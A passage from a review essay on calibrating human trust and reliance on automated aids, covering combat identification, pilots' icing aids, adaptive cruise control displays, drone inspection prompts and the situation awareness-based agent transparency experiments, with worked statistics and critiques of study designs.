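A simpler remedy is to tell people how often the aid is right. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested this with a simulated aid for preventing friendly fire. The real device has one unit on the soldier's rifle and another on the helmets of friendly troops. The rifle unit sends out a laser inquiry and the helmet unit replies, according to *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a closing report on the Canadian defence project behind the research. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown". The target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose helmet unit does not work, so the soldier has to decide how much to rely on that report.

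Twenty-four participants did the identification task with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied between conditions for all of them, but only half learned how reliable it was. The researchers measured reliance using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell enemies from friends) from response bias (how readily the person shoots when the evidence is unclear). A count of correct shots mixes the two.

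The theory also gives the best possible bias for a given situation. If the picture of a target is *L* times as probable for an enemy as for a friend, the soldier should shoot when *L* exceeds

$$
\beta^{*} = \frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{enemy})} \times \frac{V_{\text{spare friend}} + C_{\text{shoot friend}}}{V_{\text{shoot enemy}} + C_{\text{spare enemy}}} ,
$$

where *V* stands for the value of a correct decision and *C* for the cost of a wrong one. Suppose for simplicity that the second fraction is 1 and that every target is either friend or enemy. If 80 of 100 "unknown" targets are enemies, β\* is 20/80, or 0.25, and the soldier should shoot on fairly weak evidence. If only 60 are enemies, β\* is 0.67, and she should wait for better evidence. A soldier who keeps her threshold at 0.25 in both cases relies too much on the less reliable aid, even if her eyesight is perfect. By comparing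 the bias of each participant with and without the aid, Wang and his colleagues could see how far its answer had shifted the decision, and whether it had shifted it by the right amount.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves. Bryant adds that participants found it hard to estimate the reliability. This directly supports the recommendation to show past performance, because experience with the aid did not give people the same information.

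The experiment also tested whether trust links people's beliefs about a machine to how they use it. Belief in the aid's reliability correlated with trust, and trust correlated with reliance, but belief did not correlate with reliance. Bryant takes this to suggest that trust acts as an intermediary, but the results are not enough to establish that. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and each link had a correlation of 0.6, belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.36, below the roughly 0.40 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 24 people. The missing correlation is therefore consistent with Bryant's interpretation, but equally consistent with beliefs about reliability having no effect on reliance.

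In the Canadian project's second experiment, the researchers varied how the aid was switched on and the form of its answer, because the simulated aids differed from real prototypes in both respects. These features changed people's trust but generally not their reliance, so measuring only trust would have overstated how much the features mattered.

### Fixed figures and live confidence

Wang and his colleagues disclosed one figure for each condition, the aid's average reliability over many cases. Live confidence is the aid's own estimate of how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. A fixed figure can improve calibration by correcting an operator who expects too much or too little of the aid overall. It cannot improve resolution within the run it describes, because it is the same for the easiest case and the hardest. Live confidence can improve resolution if it drops when the aid is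 more likely to be wrong.

The possible gain is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the aid's probability of being right in a particular case, and let *h* be the operator's probability of being right alone. An operator who knows only the average of *c* can do no better than always follow the better of the two. An operator who sees *c* can choose the better of the two each time, so

$$
E[\max(c,h)] \;\ge\; \max(E[c],\,h).
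$$

The two sides are equal if *c* never crosses *h*. Take a pilot who handles 70 percent of icing encounters correctly on her own and an aid whose confidence takes three values, all of them accurate:

| Aid's confidence | Encounters | Correct if she follows the aid | Correct if she decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| 60 percent | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| 40 percent | 10 | 4 | 7 |
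| All | 100 | 79 | 70 |

If the pilot's screen shows only the aid's average of 79 percent, she should always follow the aid, and she gets 79 encounters right. If it shows the aid's live confidence, she follows the aid in the first row and decides alone in the other two, and she gets 85 right. A novice who is right in only 30 percent of encounters gains nothing from the live display, because he should follow the aid even when its confidence is lowest.

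The pilot also has to know how reliable she is herself, which here is 70 percent, and people are poor at comparing themselves with machines. Researchers are still working on this. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects people's trust in a machine and their confidence in themselves when the machine's reliability changes.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared two kinds of information about a decision aid in a motion-based flight simulator. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, which showed the current level and how it had changed over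 time.

The pilots who saw live confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Reversal matters because wing stalls and stalls of the tailplane, the small wing at the tail, call for largely opposite actions, so a wrong first response makes things worse until the pilot reverses it.

The same pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the group that had been told the overall figure. This is surprising because the second group only had to repeat what the experimenters had said. Perhaps those pilots came to rely on their impressions from the flight instead, while the first group could keep correcting theirs against the number on the screen. If so, showing live confidence can improve calibration as well as resolution.

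This is some of the best evidence for any of the recommendations, because the participants were professional pilots and success was measured by whether the aircraft stalled. However, a display that keeps changing may remind pilots that the aid is fallible, and they might fly more carefully for that reason alone. A third group with a display that changed at random would have shown whether this was the case.

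Live confidence also helps only to the extent that the aid's estimates are accurate. If the aid in the table showed 80 percent instead of 60 in the 30 middle encounters, the pilot would follow it in those encounters and get 82 right overall instead of 85. Designers later faced the same problem with the confidence scores of machine-learned classifiers.

In a third experiment in the Canadian project, the researchers tested ways to display the reliability of the aid's answer on a screen. They showed it either as a graphic that faded as reliability fell or as a proportion, and placed it either inside the answer or separately from it. The fading graphic improved participants' sensitivity, and placing the reliability display inside the answer made their reliance more appropriate. A soldier with little time would probably use a reliability cue more if she did not have to look elsewhere for it. Fading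 did not work, however, in a test of cruise control.

### Making the limits of cruise control visible

Adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes to keep a constant gap to the car ahead. Drivers often misjudge what it can do. In a 1995 study by Nilsson, drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to intervene because they believed the system would deal with it. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) built a display to correct such beliefs. They used ecological interface design, which Lee and See, in their 2004 guidelines, had considered promising but largely untried for this purpose.

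The researchers modelled their system on that of a 2004 Mercedes. It kept a gap of 1.5 seconds and could brake at no more than 0.28 g, a third of the car's braking power. At 25 metres a second, or 90 kilometres an hour, 1.5 seconds is 37.5 metres. If the car ahead suddenly slows by Δ*v* and then holds its new speed, the system uses up a distance of

$$
\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}, \qquad a = 0.28\,g \approx 2.75\ \text{m/s}^2
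$$

before both cars travel at the same speed again. For a drop of 5 metres a second this is 4.5 metres, and the driver can leave everything to the system. For a drop of 15 it is 41 metres, and the cars collide unless she brakes herself. She sees the other car slow down in both cases, but an ordinary dashboard does not tell her which of them she is in.

Seppelt and Lee put the relevant quantities into a single yellow shape on a small screen on the dashboard:

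| Quantity | Definition | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Distance divided by own speed | Sinks as the gap shrinks |
| Time to collision | Distance divided by closing speed | Grows taller as a collision gets nearer |
| Closing speed | Own speed minus the speed of the car ahead | Grows wider as the driver closes in faster |

While the driver was catching up or keeping pace with the car ahead, the shape was a triangle resembling a yield sign. When the car ahead pulled away, the shape became a trapezoid. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking, so a driver could see the shape approach a line before the system reached its limit. In rain, the shape's yellow faded towards grey as the radar became less reliable. If the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze and then jumped to its new position.

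The experimenters randomly assigned 24 drivers aged 25 to 40 to use a driving simulator with or without the display. Each driver completed four 20-minute drives, two by hand and two with cruise control available. In each pair, one drive had periods of dense traffic, in which the car ahead braked harder than the system could, and the other had periods of rain, in which the radar failed. Each drive with cruise control contained up to 44 failures, from barely perceptible to clearly dangerous, which happened only if the driver had engaged the system. The experimenters told all drivers about the 0.28 g limit but did not tell those with the display what the dashed lines meant.

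In traffic, drivers with the display braked more often when the system reached its limit, and they braked about equally fast however severe the failure was. Drivers without it reacted more slowly as the failures got worse. Both groups had heard that the limit was 0.28, but drivers cannot feel when the car reaches it, so the difference must come from seeing the situation develop. The two groups of pilots differed in much the same way.

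The drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as significant (p = 0.025), but their test is unreliable for so few events. If each of the five collisions were equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall into the same group one time in 16 (p = 0.06). The braking times are stronger evidence.

Seppelt and Lee's claim that the display made drivers act ahead of trouble is weaker still. They sorted 163 occasions on which drivers took over from the system into eight groups. One group consisted of 11 early interventions, nearly all in traffic and before the worst braking, and nine of these came from drivers with the display. But the overall proportion of safe interventions did not differ significantly between the displays. Drivers with the display clearly reacted better when the system reached its limit, though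 it is less certain that they foresaw this.

It is also uncertain how much of the benefit came from changes in trust, because the experiment did not measure it. The display showed the behaviour of the car ahead as well as the limits of the automation, and drivers who had it kept a more consistent gap even when they drove by hand. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a better view of the traffic. This matters for the guidelines, though not for road safety, because a display can improve reliance without changing what drivers think of the automation.

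### Why the display failed in the rain

In rain, the display did not improve drivers' responses to failures. One reason is that drivers tended to switch cruise control off, with or without the display. They braked in response to only 46 sensor failures in total, too few to detect a modest effect. Switching cruise control off also gave drivers less chance to learn how it behaved, a problem Lee and See had warned about with control automation.

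Switching off in heavy rain was also sensible, because the drivers could see the rain and didn't need a display to know that driving had become difficult. A display helps most when the cause of a failure is hard to notice or judge, such as how hard another car is braking.

The design contributed too. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour masked the more useful sign, which was that the shape had frozen. In the Canadian experiment, the graphic faded as the reliability of a single answer fell, and participants had only that answer to interpret. The drivers had to notice that a pale shape had stopped moving while they were also watching the road. Dimming a display to show lower reliability can hide evidence of what has gone wrong from the operator.

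A manufacturer could avoid some of this with a display that also works while cruise control is off. Rain can block a real radar's signal even then, so the display could show that the signal is lost. It could also show how hard the system would be braking at that moment. The driver would then learn what the system can do without depending on it, as air traffic controllers do in shadow mode. The display in the experiment already ran during manual driving, but the simulated sensor failed only when the system was on.

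### Continuous displays or occasional prompts

Seppelt and Lee found that their continuous display did not distract drivers. Some designers expect such displays to distract people from their main task, so they prefer display by exception, in which the operator sees a message only when the automation fails. In the experiment, drivers listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them, which should have taken longer if the display demanded too much attention. In the rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for drivers without it, and no less accurately. The difference in traffic was similar but narrowly missed significance.

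But people can ignore a continuous display. Okamura and Yamada (2020) demonstrated this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, where 116 participants looked for potholes with an online drone simulator. At each of up to 30 checkpoints, a participant either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined a picture of the road. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75 percent of the time. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the current reliability of the automatic inspection.

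Participants who relied too much on the drone did not change their behaviour when the indicator fell. Other groups also received a prompt: a warning sign, a falling tone, a written message or a drone with cartoon eyes. The prompt appeared when a participant had chosen automatic inspection at least twice within three checkpoints although manual inspection would have been better. The prompts changed what people chose, and in one group sensitivity was significantly higher than in the group without prompts.

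Okamura and Yamada attribute the result to the loop between trust and reliance, in which people see little new evidence until they change what they do. In this experiment, though, the evidence was always on the screen, so some participants must have overlooked it or failed to act on it. In this task, the evidence may also have been easier to overlook than the yellow triangle, which moved with every change in the traffic and lay close to the driver's line of sight. The drone's indicator was a small gauge that mattered only when the weather changed.

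The two approaches can be combined, with a continuous display for people who look at it and a prompt for those who do not. The prompt is harder to build outside the laboratory. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves and chose pictures on which people would do better than the drone, so their program could detect when a participant relied on the drone too much. A working system would have to estimate both its own reliability and the user's ability, and it could not prompt the user to check a failure it had not detected.

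### Telling operators that an aid can fail

Operators use displays during a task but can be trained beforehand. In *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) had pilots in a simulator manoeuvre around a second aircraft, with a cockpit display that predicted the flight paths of both. Such displays are an essential part of free flight, in which pilots rather than controllers keep aircraft apart. Lee and See drew on this research for their evidence about pilots who knew that the display's predictions were imperfect.

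The better division of attention that they cited depends on raw data that are easy to check. The pilots could see the present positions of both aircraft on the same display as the predictions. An operator who has to call up a dozen readings to check one diagnosis may not do it, even if he or she knows just as well that the aid is imperfect.

Training about the situations in which an aid is less reliable, which Masalonis studied in 2000, works best if failures are systematic, meaning they recur under the same conditions. An instructor can then teach people to recognise the common cause of the errors, rather than giving only the average error rate, which is all that can be taught about random errors. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, started from the premise that many failures of real automation are systematic. They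 studied sixty command teams, each made up of a person and two software agents.

### Experiencing failures in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked in 2008 whether telling people about failures is enough or whether they have to experience them. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a remedy, and the participant could check the diagnosis by calling up system readings. During training, one group saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the other was only told that this could happen.

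The researchers measured complacency by how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis the participants looked at. This partly answers Moray's objection that a small number of checks does not prove excessive trust, because the researchers compared the checks with what the task required. The answer is only partial because fully verifying every diagnosis may take more time than a busy person should spend.

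Both groups checked too little, though participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more than those who had only heard about them. This experience did not reliably stop people from following a false diagnosis. Those who followed it were among the more complacent participants, but many other complacent participants did not follow it. Checking more seems necessary but not sufficient for catching a false diagnosis, perhaps because a person can look at the right reading and still explain it away.

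The experiment had only 24 people in two groups, so it could detect a large change in checking but was unlikely to detect a change in rare mistakes. It therefore supports the recommendation to train operators on expected reliability and suggests that the training should include examples of wrong advice, but it does not show that such training prevents accidents.

### Why experience at work teaches so little about failures

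Operators might be expected to get the same lesson on the job, but good automation fails too rarely for that. If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is

$$
(1-p)^n .
$$

If automation fails on average once in 1,000 uses, 74 percent of operators will not have seen a failure after 300 uses. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, 300 uses without a failure are compatible with any failure rate up to about 1 percent (3/*n*, where *n* is the number of uses), which is ten times the true rate.

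By the same calculation, a panel that shows one operator's 300 successful runs may encourage more trust than the evidence supports. If a hundred operators pool their records, they have 30,000 uses and about 30 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate and look for conditions that the failures have in common.

Owners can also remain unaware of a limitation because the situation that reveals it never arises, or because they brake before it can. When NHTSA, the American road safety agency, tested early adopters of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. The participants' trust in the system had grown with experience, but they did not appear to have become more complacent. Only one failed to respond to the system's alerts when a critical event exceeded its limits, and most handled the tested emergencies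 well despite not knowing about this serious limitation. The alerts probably helped, but the system cannot alert drivers to a stopped vehicle that its radar does not detect.

Laboratory experiments have the opposite problem of too many failures. Seppelt and Lee's drivers faced as many as 44 in 20 minutes, which no driver would meet on the road. Seppelt and Lee suggest they may have underestimated the display's value, since people stop monitoring automation that has worked for a long time and then need the display more. This is possible, but frequent failures also gave the drivers plenty of practice in reading the triangle. A driver whose cruise control reaches its limit only twice a year might have stopped looking at the display by the time it was needed.

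Frequent failures in training can also do harm. In both the rain and the traffic, Seppelt and Lee's drivers used cruise control less while it was recovering than while it was getting worse, even at the same level of failure. Their reliance lagged behind the system's reliability, as trust had in the simulated milk plant. If a course ends with the worst failures, trainees may therefore return to work ready to switch off a system that would usually help them. It would be safer to continue the exercise until they have seen the system work normally again, and to tell them how much rarer failures are in actual use.

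## The situation awareness-based transparency model, 2012 to 2018

A driver using cruise control mainly needs to know whether it can brake hard enough. A robot that plans its own route is harder to understand. A soldier walking beside one may know exactly how often it fails but not why it has just left the path. Researchers call a robot or program an agent if it observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal.

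John Lee returned to his guidelines in early 2012, in a workshop talk called "Trust, trustworthiness, and trustability". He proposed that designers make a system more transparent by showing operators its performance, process and purpose, together with the history of all three. Of these histories, the 2004 list had included only that of performance. A history of purpose could be a list of the goals a robot has pursued since morning. Lee also wanted designers to simplify the information, for example by combining several values in one graphic, so that it would not overwhelm operators.

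In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) based the SAT model partly on this proposal. The model sets out three levels of information that an agent should show its operator. They define transparency as the quality of an interface that lets a person understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Transparency in this sense depends more on the display than on the software, so a robot can have a transparent display even if its operator cannot read its code.

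### The three levels, with a supply robot as the example

The other two sources date from 1995. Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness describes how people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's scheme for building agents divides an agent's program into beliefs (the information it holds about the world), desires (the states it should bring about) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Designers can use Endsley's theory to work out what operators need to know, and Rao and Georgeff's scheme to identify what a display could show them about the agent's program.

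Suppose a small robot carries supplies for an infantry squad and is on its way to a rally point.

| Level | What the display shows | What the soldier might read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and planned actions | Going to the rally point by the eastern path. Battery at 70 percent. |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the features of the surroundings that limit or help it | The western path is shorter, but its bridge may be too weak. |
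| 3 | The outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Arrival in 20 minutes with 45 percent battery. Mud could cost another 15 percent. |

With only the first level, the soldier sees the robot turn away from the direct path and may suspect a fault. The second level explains the turn and lets her correct it. If she knows engineers strengthened the bridge that morning, she can see that the robot is avoiding a problem that no longer exists. The third level shows her whether the battery is likely to last for the return journey.

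Chen and colleagues put uncertainty in level 3, with the predictions, although it has no separate place in Endsley's theory. It can affect the other levels too. The robot in the example is unsure about one of its reasons, that the bridge is weak. Some later experiments tested uncertainty separately from the rest of level 3.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, because nobody can project a situation without first understanding it. The levels of the SAT model are separate kinds of information, and Chen and colleagues say that an operator may not need all of them. Under time pressure, she may be able to decide from the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3), without the reasons (level 2). This is plausible, but the squad robot and base defence experiments that followed added the levels in order, comparing level 1, levels 1 and 2, and all three. None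 tested a display with only levels 1 and 3.

### From the designer's purpose to the robot's current goal

Chen and colleagues put some of performance, process and purpose in level 1, and they list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, so the three levels do not correspond to the three bases. In *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) still name all three bases in their heading for level 1.

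| Basis | Place in the SAT model |
|---|---|
| Performance | Current performance at level 1, past performance at levels 2 and 3, predicted outcomes at level 3 |
| Process | The plan and its progress at level 1, the reasons for it at level 2 |
| Purpose | The agent's current goal, at level 1 |

The model extends performance to include the agent's predictions as well as its past record. These predictions are the agent's own estimates, and a poorly designed robot may predict success just before it fails. Like the live confidence display that McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots, a prediction helps only if it is accurate.

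Lee and See wanted operators to understand how the automation works in general, while level 2 covers process more narrowly, giving the reasons for a particular plan. These reasons are quicker to read, but an operator who learns why the robot avoided one bridge does not necessarily learn how it will choose its next route.

Purpose has changed most. Chen and colleagues introduce it as the designer's intent, but their example is an unmanned vehicle's "current purpose", such as detecting threats along a route. That goal can change every few minutes without changing what engineers built the vehicle to do. If engineers tested the supply robot only on dry ground in daylight, its display can correctly show "Going to the rally point" while it drives into a marsh at night. Level 2 would reveal the danger only if the engineers had programmed the robot to recognise a marsh as a constraint. Following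 the recommendation to show the design basis and range of applications therefore requires something beyond the three levels, such as a notice on the robot or a lesson in training.

### Fitting the levels onto a screen

More transparency usually gives operators more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected this to increase their workload. They suggested limiting the increase by letting the agent do the calculations and by building the results into graphics. One of their examples, proposed by Kilgore and Voshell, is a map on which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive and fainter the less suitable its equipment is. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not send the nearest vehicle.

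Combining information can also make it harder to read. De Visser and colleagues designed an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about trust and risk through its panels, colours and positions. Chen and colleagues objected that operators would have to memorise too many combinations and might confuse two that looked nearly identical. Lee's requests for integrated displays and for simple ones can therefore conflict.

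Uncertainty is particularly hard to show. Raising the probability of success from 95 to 99 percent cuts failures by four fifths, but the change looks small. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities. In a 2002 experiment by Finger and Bisantz, which Cha and colleagues describe, people judged whether an icon stood for a friend or an enemy. They did better when the icon was only blurred to show uncertainty than when it also came with a probability.

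In 2014, Chen and colleagues also advised military designers to present outcomes as the chance of success rather than failure, because people tend to take larger risks to avoid a certain loss. This advice is more doubtful, since soldiers who see only the chance of success may think too little about failure. Showing both would be safer if the aim is appropriate trust.

### Sorting decisions into use, misuse and disuse

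Chen and colleagues also created a matrix that classifies each decision by whether the agent's advice was accurate and what the operator did with it. The matrix combines terms from signal detection theory with Parasuraman and Riley's terms for automation use and Lee and See's terms for trust.

| Advice | Operator's response | Use | Trust | Signal detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated trust | Hit |
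| Accurate | Overrides it and makes a wrong change | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Inaccurate | Overrides it and makes the right change | Proper disuse | Calibrated trust | Correct rejection |
| Inaccurate | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Inaccurate | Overrides it and makes a wrong change | Error | Error | Error |

The last row covers an operator who is right to reject the advice but does not know what to do instead. For example, she may realise that the robot is heading for a weak bridge but reroute it through a minefield. A display that shows the constraints on the route might prevent this, but one that only warns her about bad advice cannot.

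The column on trust isn't fully justified, because it infers trust from reliance, and Lee and See had distinguished the two. Someone who accepts every recommendation without checking it falls in the first row whenever the agent happens to be right. The matrix is a sound way to score reliance over many decisions, and researchers can then measure trust separately.

### The squad robot

The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated supply robot much like the one in the example. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested its display with 45 college students, who watched an icon of the robot move across a map in six scenarios.

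The researchers divided the students into three groups of 15. The first group saw only the current state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications, in green, yellow or red. The second group also saw map zones, such as rough ground or enemy fire, that marked the reasons for changes in these resources. The third group saw all this plus the resources the robot was likely to have at the end, with fainter symbols where the prediction or the zone was uncertain.

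During each scenario, the students answered questions about the robot. On the four questions used to compare all three groups, the average scores were 78.2 percent with the current state alone, 78.4 percent with reasons added and 76.0 percent with predictions added as well. The groups differed significantly when the four questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any one question. Boyce and colleagues took this as partial support for their hypothesis that situation awareness would increase with each level. That interpretation is generous, because the group with the fullest display had the lowest average.

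The students also rated their trust, on a scale from 11 to 77, and the usability of the display, from 0 to 100:

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 54.6 | 52.7 | 66.5 |
| Current state and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| Current state, reasons and predictions | 61.5 | 60.1 | 70.4 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without predictions. The change in trust differed between the groups (p = 0.045), but again no pair of groups differed significantly, and a second trust questionnaire showed no such pattern (p = 0.68). The differences in usability were not significant either. With 15 people per group, comparing two groups reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, roughly 10 points on this trust scale. Boyce and colleagues accept that the experiment is better regarded as a pilot study.

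The students' comments may be more informative than their ratings. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest display named the symbols for the current state, and none named the predictions or the signs of uncertainty. Adding a level to the screen evidently does not ensure that people will use it.

The students also had no advice to accept or reject. They only watched, so the experiment could not show whether any display made their reliance more appropriate.

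Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues redesigned the display for a second experiment, published in 2017. Each participant used four versions of it while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. A few pictures now showed the robot's goal, the main reason for its plan (such as saving time) and the resources the plan would use. A solid red square beside the battery meant the robot would certainly lose one level of charge, and a faint square meant it might lose another.

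In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a review of their own research programmes, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) report that participants understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its next state better and trusted it more when the display included all three levels than when it stopped at the second, the robot's reasons. The effects were modest. The display accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in understanding and 10 percent of the variation in trust. Participants' reported workload did not differ between the displays.

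Marking which information was uncertain brought no further benefit. Trust was only slightly lower than in the version without these markings, and the difference was not significant. Cha and colleagues write that the markings seemed to undo the gains, since trust and awareness were no longer significantly higher than with the plainer displays. The experiment is weak evidence that the markings do harm, but it also provides no reason to add them to this robot's display.

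### Choosing between two plans in IMPACT

In the IMPACT project's experiments, participants commanded unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles that protected a military base on the coast. For each mission, they chose between plan A, which an agent recommended, and plan B, which it ranked second. In three of every eight missions, plan B was better because of information that the agent lacked but that participants could see in an on-screen alert, such as a change in the weather or in the state of a road.

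Always accepting plan A would therefore be right in 62.5 percent of missions. Greater trust does not necessarily lead to more right decisions. Suppose plan A is better in 50 of 80 missions and plan B is better in the other 30. An operator who accepts plan A in 40 of the 50 missions where it is better, and in 12 of the 30 where plan B is better, makes 40 + 18 = 58 right decisions. If a new display increases her trust so that she accepts plan A in five more missions of each kind, she follows the agent in 62 missions instead of 52 but still makes 45 + 13 = 58 right decisions. A display improves her decisions only if it adds more correct acceptances of plan A than incorrect ones.

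In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave each participant three versions of the display: the plans alone, the plans with reasons, and the plans with reasons and predictions, including some uncertainty. A divided circle showed how heavily the agent had weighted factors such as vehicle speed and sensor coverage. Participants could compare these reasons with the alerts. If the agent had preferred plan A because its boats were fast, but an alert reported rough seas, they had grounds to choose plan B.

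Two accounts of the results differ on the value of the predictions. According to the 2018 review, participants performed best with all three levels, and were also best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Cha and colleagues report that reasons improved performance but predictions added hardly anything, although they did increase trust. Mike Barnes and Jessie Chen co-wrote both accounts. The advantage reported in the review may have been small and uncertain, which would reconcile the two. In both accounts, participants performed better with the fullest display than with the plainest, without taking longer to decide or reporting more workload.

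Kimberly Stowers and her colleagues revised the interface and repeated the experiment, separating uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants performed best when the display showed uncertainty, but they took significantly longer to respond. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) also found that showing uncertainty appeared to make the interface less usable, even though operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. A designer who only asked users which version they preferred might therefore have removed information that helped them.

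To explain why showing uncertainty helped here but not with the squad robot, Cha and colleagues point to the time available. Soldiers under threat need to understand a display at a glance, while someone comparing two plans can study the details. The content differed as well. In Stowers's interface, text gave the cause of the uncertainty, for instance that the agent had no information about the condition of the road near the east gate. An operator could look for that fact in the alerts and choose a plan accordingly. The squad robot's faint symbols showed only that something was uncertain, and participants had no decision to make with that information. The revised interface also placed the uncertainty symbol level with the text that explained it, so part of the benefit may have come from the layout.

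### RoboLeader's reasons and the time stamp

RoboLeader was an agent that helped one operator manage several robots. In earlier research it had reduced operators' workload and improved their performance, but when it was highly autonomous, they tended to accept its decisions without enough checking. Julia Wright and colleagues tested whether giving operators the reasons for RoboLeader's recommendations would counteract this complacency. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route.

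In the first of two experiments, participants had information about the original route but not about the alternative. The wording of the message made a clear difference:

| RoboLeader's message | Complacency | Route choices | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended change only | Higher | Worse | Higher |
| Change and reason, "Dense fog ahead" | Lower | Better | Lower |
| Change, reason and age of the information, "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour" | Higher | Worse | Higher |

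The reason helped participants without increasing the workload they reported. But when the researchers also stated how old the information was, participants did about as badly as those who received no reason.

The 2018 review attributes the result partly to too much information and partly to ambiguity. The distinction matters because a designer would shorten a message that is too long but clarify one that is ambiguous. Ambiguity seems the more likely explanation, because "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour" is short. Fog from an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and a busy operator who cannot tell which may simply accept the recommendation. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the only message with more information was also the ambiguous one. A message such as "Dense fog ahead, reported 1 hour ago, likely to last until noon" would contain even more information but be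 less ambiguous.

In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the effect of RoboLeader's reasons depended on how prone they were to complacency. Without reasons, people who described themselves as prone to complacency behaved no differently from the others. When RoboLeader gave reasons, whether or not it also showed the age of the information, they performed worse than people who were less prone to it. The reasons seemed to harm them more than they helped anyone. Perhaps participants who could already compare the routes had little use for the reasons, and some stopped comparing once they had a plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of reasoning to the operator and their existing knowledge, but nobody had yet built a display that did so.

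### Should transparency raise trust or lower it?

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." If an agent is unreliable, a good display should reveal that and lower the operator's trust. This follows from Lee and See's first recommendation, to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

The experimenters did not follow the recommendation to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Boyce, Chen and colleagues listed it first in their summary of the guidelines, but two pages later hypothesised that more transparency would raise trust. They concluded that transparent displays had raised it, although no two groups differed significantly. The 2018 review also presents higher trust as a favourable result for the squad robot and for IMPACT.

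The ratings alone cannot show whether trust was too low before, because a rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared with how often an agent's preferred plan is best, such as in 62.5 percent of missions. Mercado and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting how often participants accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. Their case for transparency would be just as strong without the trust ratings. If Cha and colleagues are right that predictions increased trust but not performance, the ratings suggest a benefit that does not appear in participants' decisions.

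The clearest warning against choosing messages by their trust ratings comes from the RoboLeader experiment in which giving reasons reduced complacency. The participants who made the best route choices also reported the least trust, so a developer who picked the message with the highest trust rating would have picked one that led to worse choices.

The 2018 review offers a possible defence of higher trust ratings. A display that shows when an agent is uncertain may increase trust in a less reliable agent, because operators learn that its warnings about its limits are accurate. This need not contradict the 2014 claim if trust is specific enough to differ between plans. Suppose an operator expects 70 percent of an agent's plans to succeed. A new display marks a quarter of the plans as uncertain, and she learns to expect success in 50 percent of these and 90 percent of the rest. Her average expectation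 rises to 80 percent, although her trust in the marked plans falls by 20 points. If those figures match the agent's real record, both changes are appropriate. A single rating at the end of the experiment would show only the rise, so researchers need to ask about the marked and unmarked plans separately.

Tove Helldin and colleagues also found in a 2014 study that operators trusted an automated classifier more and identified more targets correctly when they saw how accurate and how uncertain the sensors were. However, these operators took longer and had a higher workload. Later reviews across laboratories examined these drawbacks more widely.

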